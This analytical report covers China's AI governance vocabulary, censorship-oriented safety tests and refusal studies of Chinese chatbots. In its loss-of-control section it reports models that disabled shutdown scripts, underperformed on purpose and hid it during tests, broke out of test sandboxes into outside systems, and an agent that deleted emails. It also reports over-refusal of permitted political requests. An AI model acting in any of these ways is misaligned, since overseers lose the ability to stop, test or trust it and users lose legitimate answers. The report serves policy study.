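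The plan's 13 points mainly concern the supply of clean power, data centers, open-source software, shared data and training for what China calls the Global South, roughly the developing countries. Under the plan, governments should become "leaders and pacesetters" in using AI for health care, education and transport. They should also assess these systems regularly for safety and strictly protect privacy. The plan contains no procedure for a patient or parent who thinks an AI system made a mistake.

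A year later China put the phrase into a treaty. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal, the organization will follow the UN Charter, "adhere to a people-centered approach" and aim to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries among the founders. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. These governments range from an electoral democracy like Brazil to one-party states and an absolute monarchy. They could accept "people-centered" without agreeing on what a citizen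 may demand from a government, which would have been difficult.

Xi called for a people-centered approach at the World AI Conference the next day, in a speech that also covered human control of AI, culture and inequality. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of national cultures, and that rich countries' lead in the technology must not create a "new historical injustice". During the conference, China's planning agency released ten case studies of cooperation abroad. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that this edition emphasized the people-centered approach more than the previous two.

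*A vision for AI development* (2026), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, makes the cultural argument that a few developed economies use their platforms to spread uniform content, and that local cultures may fade as a result. Its examples of the alternative are mostly about heritage, such as software that matches broken pieces of the Terracotta Army. The problem is real, since a model trained mainly on English will serve Hausa or Lao speakers badly. But the phrase "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries" implies that culture belongs to the country, which is less help to a minority whose own government discourages its language.

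### Two UN resolutions compared

The closest comparison of Chinese and American wording comes from two AI resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March. China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. China's 27 original co-sponsors included Nigeria, Indonesia, Pakistan and Cuba, and more than 140 countries eventually backed the text.

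China's July text borrowed its definition of good AI from the American text of March. The March text described such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and international law, privacy preserving, oriented to sustainable development and responsible. The July text ended the list after international law and added the vision of a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society". It does not contain the word "privacy". The added phrase goes back to a UN summit in Geneva in December 2003, two months after Hu's plenum, and is not Chinese in origin.

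The passages on human rights differ more. In March the Assembly called on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. In the corresponding July paragraph, it only emphasized that states and others must respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. The table also includes the nearby paragraphs on what governments should do.

| | US-led resolution, March 2024 | China-led resolution, July 2024 |
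|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Everyone, especially people in vulnerable situations and those whom automated decisions harm | Everyone in general terms; developing countries; groups such as women, disabled people and the rural poor |
| Against whom or what | Governments first, then other users of AI | Poverty, exclusion, biased algorithms and breaches of the UN Charter |
| With what remedy | Stopping the system; explanation, human review or redress | Money, training, technology transfer, more languages in training data, action against bias |

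Suppose a poor country uses AI to decide which families receive food aid, and the software wrongly removes a widow from the list. Under the July resolution, richer countries would already have helped pay for the system and train its staff, the software would work in her language, and the government would have looked for bias against people like her. These measures might well have prevented the mistake. If they did not, the March resolution encourages the government to tell her why she lost the aid and have a person review the decision, or to give her effective redress.

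The American text is weaker than the table suggests. General Assembly resolutions like this one are not binding. The passage on redress only "encourages" states to act, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities, and it lists redress as one example among several. The Assembly did not appoint anyone to decide which systems violate human rights law. Both resolutions also leave out military AI. China's July resolution reaffirms the March one by name, so China did not reject the earlier language. The July resolution also covers a narrower subject, capacity-building, where a clause on appeals would be less expected.

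One difference between the English texts disappears in Chinese. The March resolution uses the phrase "keeping the human person at the centre", which points to the individual. The official Chinese text translates both this phrase and "human-centric", a few lines earlier, as 以人为本. The Chinese version of China's draft also uses 以人为本 for both "human-centric" and "people-centred". Since both resolutions were first written in English, 以人为本 here is the UN's translation rather than Beijing's choice of words.

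### The argument for putting access first

After the July vote, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, linked "people-centered" to development. *Narrowing the Gap* (Hussain, 2024) quotes him as hoping to carry out the resolution by "prioritizing development and following a people-centered approach". On this view, the main injustice in AI is that most of the world does not have it. A right to appeal against a medical algorithm is of little use in a district with no clinic, and a government without computers, engineers or data in its own languages has to accept whatever foreign companies offer.

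Many developing countries have their own reasons to agree. The July resolution describes poverty as the greatest global challenge and warns that developing countries may fall further behind. The South Centre (2024), an organization of developing countries, says it aims for AI that is ethical, equitable and "beneficial to all". Governments that have seen richer countries attach political conditions to aid may also prefer an offer that comes with a promise to respect their sovereignty. People's Daily's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also fully agreed with Xi's proposals in Shanghai.

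Some of China's offers are concrete. It plans to open AI application centers with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and to let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. A flood warning that arrives a few hours earlier protects people whatever their government is like. China also promises 5,000 training places over five years, but that would average only seven or eight a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The newspaper's examples of benefits already delivered are clinics in Saudi Arabia and driverless logistics in Singapore, both exports to rich countries.

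### The missing claim against the state

The objection is that China's texts protect people from almost everyone except their own government. *Beijing Review* blames two groups for diverting AI from people-centered purposes: countries with "tech-hegemony thinking" and "certain capital groups" that chase short-term gains. The remedies it describes include the Beijing Internet Court holding companies liable for copying people's voices with AI, and the market regulator punishing the theft of algorithms. These protections are useful, and a court ruling helps an actor whose voice a company has cloned more than a declaration does. But the magazine gives no example of a citizen who challenged a ministry or the police.

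The sovereignty clause widens the gap. If a government orders a foreign AI company to identify who wrote critical messages, the company can comply with the Global AI Governance Initiative by obeying local law. Under the March resolution, it would at least have to ask whether the system was compatible with human rights law.

Chinese officials could answer that remedies belong in domestic legislation, and that China's legislation already provides some. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made by automation alone. These rights are more specific than anything in either UN resolution. However, the law makes wide exceptions for state bodies, and the courts that would apply it are under Party leadership.

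The need for access does not explain the omission either. The American resolution calls for technology transfer, financing and an end to the digital divide alongside its paragraphs on human rights, and no country asked for a vote on it. China accepted wording on challenges and redress drafted by other governments at the G20 in 2019 and at the UN in March 2024, but it has not put such wording into the Initiative, the July resolution or the Action Plan.

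## How do these words carry social-stability aims?

In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council promised better schools, hospitals and pensions and, in the same paragraph, a more orderly society. It wrote that AI can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", in DigiChina's translation, and warn officials early of major developments. It said this gives AI "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". A city government could use a system that infers the public mood from millions of messages to learn that a hospital is turning patients away, or that the patients' families plan to protest outside it, and the State Council did not separate these uses.

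The plan's next passage covers risks and includes social stability among the things AI could upset. Officials were to use AI to maintain order while making sure the technology did not disrupt it.

### How *anquan* came to include politics

*Anquan* covers so much partly because of the "holistic view of national security" (总体国家安全观), which Xi introduced in April 2014 at the first meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. He listed eleven fields, including political, military, economic, cultural, societal and ecological security. Official lists now contain about twenty, and AI is one of them. Under the 2015 National Security Law, the people's security is the purpose of national security work and political security is its root.

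Political security means the safety of the Party's leadership and the socialist system. It includes ideology because Party leaders believe that a government can lose power by losing ideological debates, and they often cite the Soviet Union as proof. The 2015 law therefore requires the state to keep the leading position in ideology. On this view, a chatbot that convinced its users that China needs competitive elections would endanger national security, even if it made no factual errors and had not been hacked.

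In October 2025 the legislature wrote the doctrine into the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, with effect from 1 January 2026. Under Article 3, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, cybersecurity work upholds the Party's leadership and implements the holistic approach. The legislature also added state support for using AI to defend networks and for improving the security of AI itself.

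### From principle to obligation

The Governance Principles of 2019 mentioned "societal security", but nobody could punish a company for ignoring them. CAC and other departments then issued a series of binding rules on what AI systems show or tell the public. The dates come from a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

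| Rules | In force from | Services | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | 1 March 2022 | News feeds, rankings, search results | File the algorithm with CAC, explain it to users, promote "mainstream" values |
| Deep synthesis rules | 10 January 2023 | Artificial or altered text, images, sound and video | Label the content, verify users' identities, keep out illegal information |
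| Generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Chatbots and other generators open to the public | Uphold core socialist values, use lawful training data, moderate content, handle complaints |
| AI companion measures | 15 July 2026 | Chatbots that offer a continuing emotional relationship | Prevent dependence, protect minors, keep out the same political content |

The "core socialist values" are twelve words the Party adopted in 2012. They include patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, freedom and equality, so a developer can't work out from the list what a model may say about elections. Article 4 of the generative AI measures is more specific. It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, harms the national image, or undermines social stability. The same sentence also forbids terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and "false and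 harmful information".

Companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China are exempt. Before launching a service, a provider needs a security assessment and must file the algorithm with CAC if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The quoted wording is from *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and Princeton. Like the entry on public opinion in the AI ethics review, this criterion concerns a system's influence rather than its capability.

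CAC enforces the measures. By its count, 238 generative AI services completed the filing process in 2024. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" and reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. It also reported that other companies, including 360, had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" (Pan and Xu's translation).

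### Rules for AI companions

CAC published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025. The law firm Han Kun says press reports of extreme incidents had sped up its work. CAC and four other departments, including the police ministry, issued the final measures on 10 April 2026.

Most of the measures protect users from the product. According to Latham & Watkins, providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion. The service must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. It must stop when a user asks to leave and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. If a user shows clear signs of planning suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

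Article 8 combines these protections with political ones. It bans emotional manipulation and encouragement of self-harm, along with incitement to subvert the state and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of its past that depart from the official version. Training data must also conform to core socialist values. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small sum for a big company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

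Han Kun noted in January 2026 that China still had no AI-specific statute. The first article of the companion measures instead cites laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and a regulation on protecting minors online. In May, CAC and two other departments issued policy opinions on AI agents, which a CAC official explained in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao (2026) sees a move from broad principles to detailed operational rules. This has so far happened mostly below the level of a national AI law.

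### What the security test contains

TC260 turned the duty to uphold core socialist values into something a company can test. Its technical document of February 2024, available in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), lists 31 risks and sets pass rates. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 with the same risks and pass rates, as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) shows. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard.

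The standard is formally voluntary, but it supports the filing process that public services must complete. Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it assessed itself, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, had to sign the report, although one person could sign in two capacities.

For the main test, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might provoke a bad answer. TC260 requires at least 50 questions for each risk concerning socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

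| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions | Share of a 2,000-question bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Violations of other people's rights, including privacy | 7 | 140 | 7% |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 | 2% |
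| Company's choice | – | 870 | 43.5% |

The "socialist values" group includes violence and pornography, which are not political in the ordinary sense. Three of its eight risks are plainly about the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. They account for at least 150 questions, or 7.5 percent of the question bank. Terrorism, ethnic hatred and false information are harder to classify, because an official can apply these headings to a real danger or to a critic. Counting them as political doubles the share to 15 percent. Privacy and personal information account for only 40 questions, or 2 percent, the same as accuracy and reliability combined.

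These are minimums, so a cautious company could devote all 870 free questions to the three plainly political risks, which would then make up 51 percent of the bank.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A sample of 1,000 from a bank with only the minimum 150 political questions would contain about 75 of them. The main test is a weak political filter because a model could give a forbidden answer to all 75 and still pass with 92.5 percent if it got everything else right.

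A separate test of refusals is stricter. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the values and discrimination groups. TC260 doesn't require any on privacy, commercial violations or reliability. Testers draw at least 300 of the questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent, so it may answer no more than 15 in a sample of 300. If the company writes 500 questions, with only 20 for each of the three plainly political risks, about 36 of the 300 would concern those risks, and a model that answered all of them would fail.

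TC260 also tries to prevent models from refusing too much. The company writes another 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse at most 5 percent of a sample. The questions cover 13 topics, nine of them about China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. Even with the minimum of 20 questions per topic, China's political system and history together make up 8 percent of the bank, so a model that declined every question about them would fail.

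To pass, a company's chatbot therefore has to discuss the political system without saying anything forbidden about it, and can't simply stay silent on politics. The 2024 document also asked companies to check what users typed during every conversation, "so as to guide the model to generate positive content" (CSET's translation, with the Chinese term omitted).

The filtering begins before training. Developers may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". They also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk. They must update the library at least once a week. The names of protesters and the nicknames people invent to avoid censors change that fast, unlike ways of insulting women or old people.

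One clause in the 2024 document connected this test with the older dispute over foreign technology by requiring companies to assess whether supplies of chips, software and computing power were stable. The 2025 standard omits the clause.

The 2025 standard is also less rigid than its percentages make it seem. The 90 percent requirement is in the main text, but the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

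### Where the aims agree and where they conflict

Much of what the authorities want would be uncontroversial in Europe or the United States. A fake video of a finance director ordering a bank transfer hurts the company, and a label on the video might prevent the fraud. Parents in most countries would not want a chatbot to encourage a depressed teenager to harm herself. Hospitals need accurate answers from AI. In these cases, public order, individual interests and good engineering require much the same thing.

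The duties to verify users' identities and to protect their privacy are harder to reconcile. If a service knows who its users are, the police can trace both a swindler who makes fake videos and someone who makes a satirical one about a provincial governor.

The most serious difficulty is that social-stability aims can conflict with accuracy. The generative AI measures require providers to improve the accuracy of their content, and TC260 wants answers to agree with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". These two standards seldom differ in chemistry, but in politics "mainstream" is close to "official". Someone who asks what happened in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989 should learn that soldiers killed protesters and bystanders, yet that answer may count as harming the national image. A model can avoid trouble with the regulator by refusing to answer, but then the user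 learns nothing.

Emotional companions make the conflict more personal. Suppose an elderly woman tells her AI companion about her father, whom Red Guards beat to death in 1966, and asks why nobody stopped them. The provider must look after her mental health and also avoid any account of those years that a censor could call historical nihilism. A careful model could console her without answering, which might be adequate therapy but would not be an honest conversation.

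### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu measured the results by putting the same 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. Many of the questions were about events censored on social media or topics the government had blocked on Wikipedia. They tested some models in 2023 and others in 2025, and generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Chinese-language training data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups of models.

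Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This may have been deliberate evasion or an ordinary fabrication by a model with no training data about him, but either one misinforms the user. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, within the American range, so models that refuse often don't always give more false answers.

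The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that general caution or poor quality doesn't fully explain the Chinese models' refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the study from before the generative AI measures took effect. That fits the theory that regulation caused the refusals, though ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison does not prove causation.

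*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found a similar figure using material from Wikipedia pages. DeepSeek refused 30.9 percent of the time on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. But a refusal is not always censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about others, though some "refusals" were admissions that the model didn't know who the politician was.

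In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed a better test of the political motive. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place, using Beijing or Shanghai in one version, Washington or Atlanta in another, and invented towns in a third. The models from Chinese companies were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China. General caution cannot explain this, because the rest of the request was identical.

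The requests also varied in whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organize other people, and in whether the cause favored or opposed the government. Organizing mattered more than the cause, and the Chinese models refused requests to mobilize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left harsh criticism alone but removed posts that might bring people together. The pattern also matches the concern with "social mobilization" in the generative AI measures.

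The models were less selective than those censors. They also refused some criticism that didn't call for action, although they could tell criticism from organizing when asked to classify it. Liu and colleagues think companies may refuse too much because leaving forbidden content available is riskier for them than blocking permitted content. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests, but this result is weak because about a quarter of the ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least as large.

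It is harder to tell which part of the system applies the restriction. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from the other models' answers, but a version on Amazon's cloud gave answers that did not. On sensitive American topics, both versions answered much like the other models. This suggests that some of the control depends on how a company runs the model.

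Other evidence points to the model itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that its researchers interpreted as alignment with the Chinese government. Liu and colleagues also found more refusals about China among models that anyone can download and run. If a company in Kenya builds a history tutor on such a model, Chinese limits on speech could affect its pupils even if no Chinese official ever considered them.

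American companies' models, like Chinese ones, can extend political restrictions abroad. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had testers in Australia ask ten models from American companies and DeepSeek about countries that restrict speech, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes responded as though those countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere, which the Board calls "censorship-by-proxy".

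### The official case and the human-rights case

CAC justifies its rules by pointing to the harm that false or manipulative content can do at scale. In a 2019 interview about online audio and video, a CAC official warned that people could use deepfakes to endanger national security and disrupt social order, creating "political security risks". The official noted that China had 759 million users of online video. A fake could therefore spread widely, but the figure doesn't measure how often fakes cause unrest. Governments that hold competitive elections also worry about a convincing fake appearing just before a vote.

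The case for the companion rules is more concrete. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence and information security among the growing risks that led to the rules. A ban on designing companions to create dependence restrains companies that profit when lonely people stay online, and users can benefit from it whether or not they share the Party's politics.

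Human-rights critics object that the authorities use the same system to stop people learning about their own government. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, in simplified Chinese, using accounts that gave New York as their location. All three followed Beijing's official line closely, especially on the integrity of the political system. The location matters because Chinese censorship law does not apply to a person in New York, who may still prefer to ask questions in Chinese.

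Pan and Xu's tests support the critics' factual claims and show that the restrictions harm ordinary users as well as dissidents. When the researchers asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a slogan praising Mao is carved into the rocks nearby. Evasive answers do more harm to people who don't already know the forbidden history, because they may never realize that there was something to learn.

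Refusals are also harder for outsiders to monitor than deleted posts. Researchers can find and count missing posts, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. Both the generative AI measures and the companion measures require companies to give users a way to complain. But a company risks punishment if its chatbot gives a forbidden answer, while too many refusals risk failing a test whose questions the company may have written itself.

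## When did "controllable" come to cover loss of control of advanced AI?

Regulators who set rules on what chatbots may say assume that companies can make their models comply. Since September 2024, Chinese officials have also written about AI that no company or regulator could control. They still use the word "controllable" when discussing this risk, but now often alongside its opposite, *shikong* ("loss of control").

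### Where "always under human control" comes from

In July 2026, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The science ministry's expert committee had already used this phrase in the Ethical Norms of September 2021, which seems to be its earliest official use. The State Council's 2017 plan and the 2019 Governance Principles call for controllable AI but do not contain the phrase.

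Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on research organizations to keep AI under human control and make it more explainable and predictable. CAICT's 2024 report on risk governance quoted a different line from the initiative, on making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer.

The formula's wording stayed the same while responsibility for control moved from the person using the system to the company building it and then to the state. In 2021 the formula followed a list of things people may do, such as leaving an interaction with AI or halting a system. In 2023 it was a task for developers. In 2026 Xi put it after a call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which are mostly the work of governments.

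In July 2024, between the last two texts, the Party Central Committee's third plenum resolved to establish a system for supervising AI *anquan*. The clause appears in a paragraph on public safety that also covers food, medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity, so the leaders were probably thinking more of dangers to the public than of dependence on foreign chips. It is unclear from the clause whether they had runaway AI in mind. A study guide for Party officials criticized unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety, which suggests at least that the clause was about more than censorship.

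At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi asked for almost the same measures as he would in 2026. The stated purpose in 2025 was AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", which could describe a dependable product, but by July 2026 the purpose was human control of AI.

### Version 1.0: a danger that nobody could rule out

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, two months after the plenum. It was the first Chinese AI safety framework to include an explicit future loss-of-control scenario, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TC260 could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

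The idea was already familiar abroad, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union mentioned "unintended issues of control". But TC260 was more specific, describing a sequence in which an AI first gains the means to act and later challenges people.

TC260's countermeasures did not match the scenario. It classed loss of control as an ethical risk, and for ethical risks it recommended filtering training data to prevent discrimination and equipping AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety with efficient emergency controls. Such controls would help if a hospital's AI began giving patients the wrong doses, but would be no use against an AI that had already copied itself to computers in another country.

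A separate proposal came closer to addressing loss of control. TC260 wanted the authorities to register AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, which it did not specify, and to require protection throughout the systems' life cycle.

### Version 2.0: a sudden leap

In September 2025 TC260 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. Officials could respond to a slow improvement with new tests and rules, but after a sudden leap they would have to rely on whatever was already in place.

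TC260 also added a fifth governance principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). In an interpretation later published on the cyberspace regulator's website, an expert wrote that the principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose", as The Straits Times reported.

In China Daily, the law scholar Wen Yuheng says version 2.0 also added a set of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI and attention to "derivative" risks, such as AI's effects on employment and ethics. CAICT and JD had applied "trustworthy" to individual products, but TC260 now used the word in a principle that also covers a danger to all of humanity.

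### Version 3.0: behavior that has already happened

The largest change came with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It still includes a possible escape from human control among the derivative risks, but also lists early signs of this among the defects of current models. Under the heading "behavior deviates from expectations", TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, give itself system permissions, get around protections, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse users' instructions.

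A box beside this entry gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models received an instruction to shut down and kept working, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in a test, deliberately performed worse and concealed what they had done, to get a more favorable assessment.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

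The last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TC260 names neither company.

The drafters conclude that such behavior challenges operational controllability, interruptibility and the validity of safety tests. This gives "controllable" a more precise meaning than anything in the speeches does. To test interruptibility, a laboratory could give an agent 200 tasks, order it to stop at a random moment in each, and count how often it stopped within ten seconds without taking further action. In half the tasks, the agent could be able to edit the shutdown script. If it stopped in 99 of the 100 tasks where it could not edit the script but only 80 of the 100 where it could, the laboratory would have evidence that the agent interferes with its own shutdown.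 The result would hold outside the test only if the agent behaved the same way there, so the validity of tests is a separate problem.

In the preface, TC260 goes beyond present behavior to discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. TC260 describes this process as "self-accelerating" and writes that the question of whether people can keep up with it calls for "attention and vigilance".

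A simple calculation shows why this worries regulators. Suppose a new generation of a model takes 12 months to build, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by 20 percent. The intervals are then 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months, and in general

*Tₙ = 12 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹*

By the fifth interval, an ethics committee that checks a project every six months could miss a whole generation. If nothing slowed the process, even an endless series of generations would take no more than 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. In practice, chip and electricity shortages and the time needed for experiments would slow it long before then, and the 20 percent is only an assumption.

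| Version | Loss of control | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Emergency controls in sensitive sectors; registration of the most capable systems |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | A principle on preventing loss of control; principles for trustworthy AI |
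| 3.0 (September 2026) | Models already resist shutdown and deceive testers; AI has begun to improve itself | A framework for managing agent risks; safety guidelines for developers, deployers, operators and users |

In its general principles, TC260 also calls for research into rules that all sides could accept for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks. Its list of dangers that require prompt action ends with threats to human survival and development.

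### One list, four kinds of danger

Most of version 3.0 is about more ordinary problems. The table sorts some of the risks in that version by the four senses of the official vocabulary. The last column is an inference from the nature of each risk.

| Sense | Risks in version 3.0 | Where the danger comes from | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reliability | Invented facts, opaque reasoning, badly labeled data, poor performance in unusual conditions | Defects in the model or its data | Better engineering and testing |
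| Technological self-reliance | Loss of foreign chips, software, tools or services | Foreign governments | Domestic or alternative suppliers |
| Social and political stability | Malicious instructions or bad training data that lead a model to produce illegal information | Attackers, or whoever wrote the data | Filters and refusals |
| Human control | Models that refuse instructions or deceive testers; agents that launch cyberattacks on their own; AI that escapes control | The AI itself | Strong isolation, and a shutdown mechanism the AI cannot alter |

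TC260's section on inherent risks, those arising from the technology itself, has 17 entries. One covers foreign supply cut-offs, another covers models that break rules and deceive testers, and two mention illegal information. Most of the others describe familiar software faults, and a few don't fit any of the four senses. Leaking personal data, for example, mainly harms the person concerned, whether or not the system is reliable or under control.

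Progress on one of these problems may not help with another. A model running entirely on Chinese chips can still disable its shutdown script, and one that refuses every forbidden political question can still hide its abilities from testers.

The aims can also conflict, most clearly over open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers promote them partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. The Straits Times reported that after the July break-in, Hugging Face analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. A model that is already downloaded is also a safe choice for a company worried about being cut off.

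But TC260 warns that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that its maker cannot repair every copy. If a dangerous flaw is discovered after half a million downloads, the maker can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. TC260 finds other faults in closed models, where the maker alone designs the safety rules, outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. It doesn't say which kind is safer.

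"Loss of control" also covers a wide range of events. TC260 uses *shikong* for a single robot going wrong in a warehouse or on a production line, where the failure could spread to other machines. It uses the same word for agents that exceed their instructions, and it presents AI escaping human control altogether as a distant possibility. Counting how often the word appears would therefore be a poor way to measure how much the drafters fear superintelligence.

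### The rules for agents

Wen says version 3.0 gives attention to agents because what they do online can now directly affect the physical world.

TC260 sorts the risks specific to agents into four groups: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, use of outside tools, and memory. The OpenClaw agent that deleted a company executive's emails failed in two of these areas, memory and permissions.

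The framework for managing these risks is the longest of version 3.0's three appendices. It takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, nearly a fifth of the total, while the appendix on principles for trustworthy AI takes up two. The remaining appendix explains how to grade risks. A system's grade depends on how intelligent it is and on where and how widely people use it, and the countermeasures should match the grade. The same model could therefore need tighter control in a power station than in a video game.

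CAC had already addressed agents in May 2026, in "implementation opinions" issued with the planning commission and the industry ministry. In Sinocism's translation, agents are systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The departments call on developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behavior. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Under the opinions, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

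That last demand is hard to apply literally. If an agent performs 2,000 operations in an hour and a person needs five seconds to check each one, checking them all would take almost three hours. In practice, the user can approve only important steps, such as payments, and keep the power to stop everything else. Whoever decides which steps are important then has much of the control.

The departments issued the opinions to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims to spread AI throughout the economy and public services. Their title includes both "standardized application" and "innovative development" of agents. So the same document that covers operational loss of control is also meant to get more agents into use.

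### What Chinese developers have to do

No Chinese rule described so far specifically requires developers to test whether a model resists shutdown, deceives its testers or can copy itself, and none requires them to stop training a model that does. The rules' requirements depend largely on who will use the system.

| Text | Who it affects | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Services open to the public in China | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion; control of content | Binding |
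| AI companion measures (2026) | Chatbots offering emotional relationships | Among other duties, stopping when the user asks to leave | Binding |
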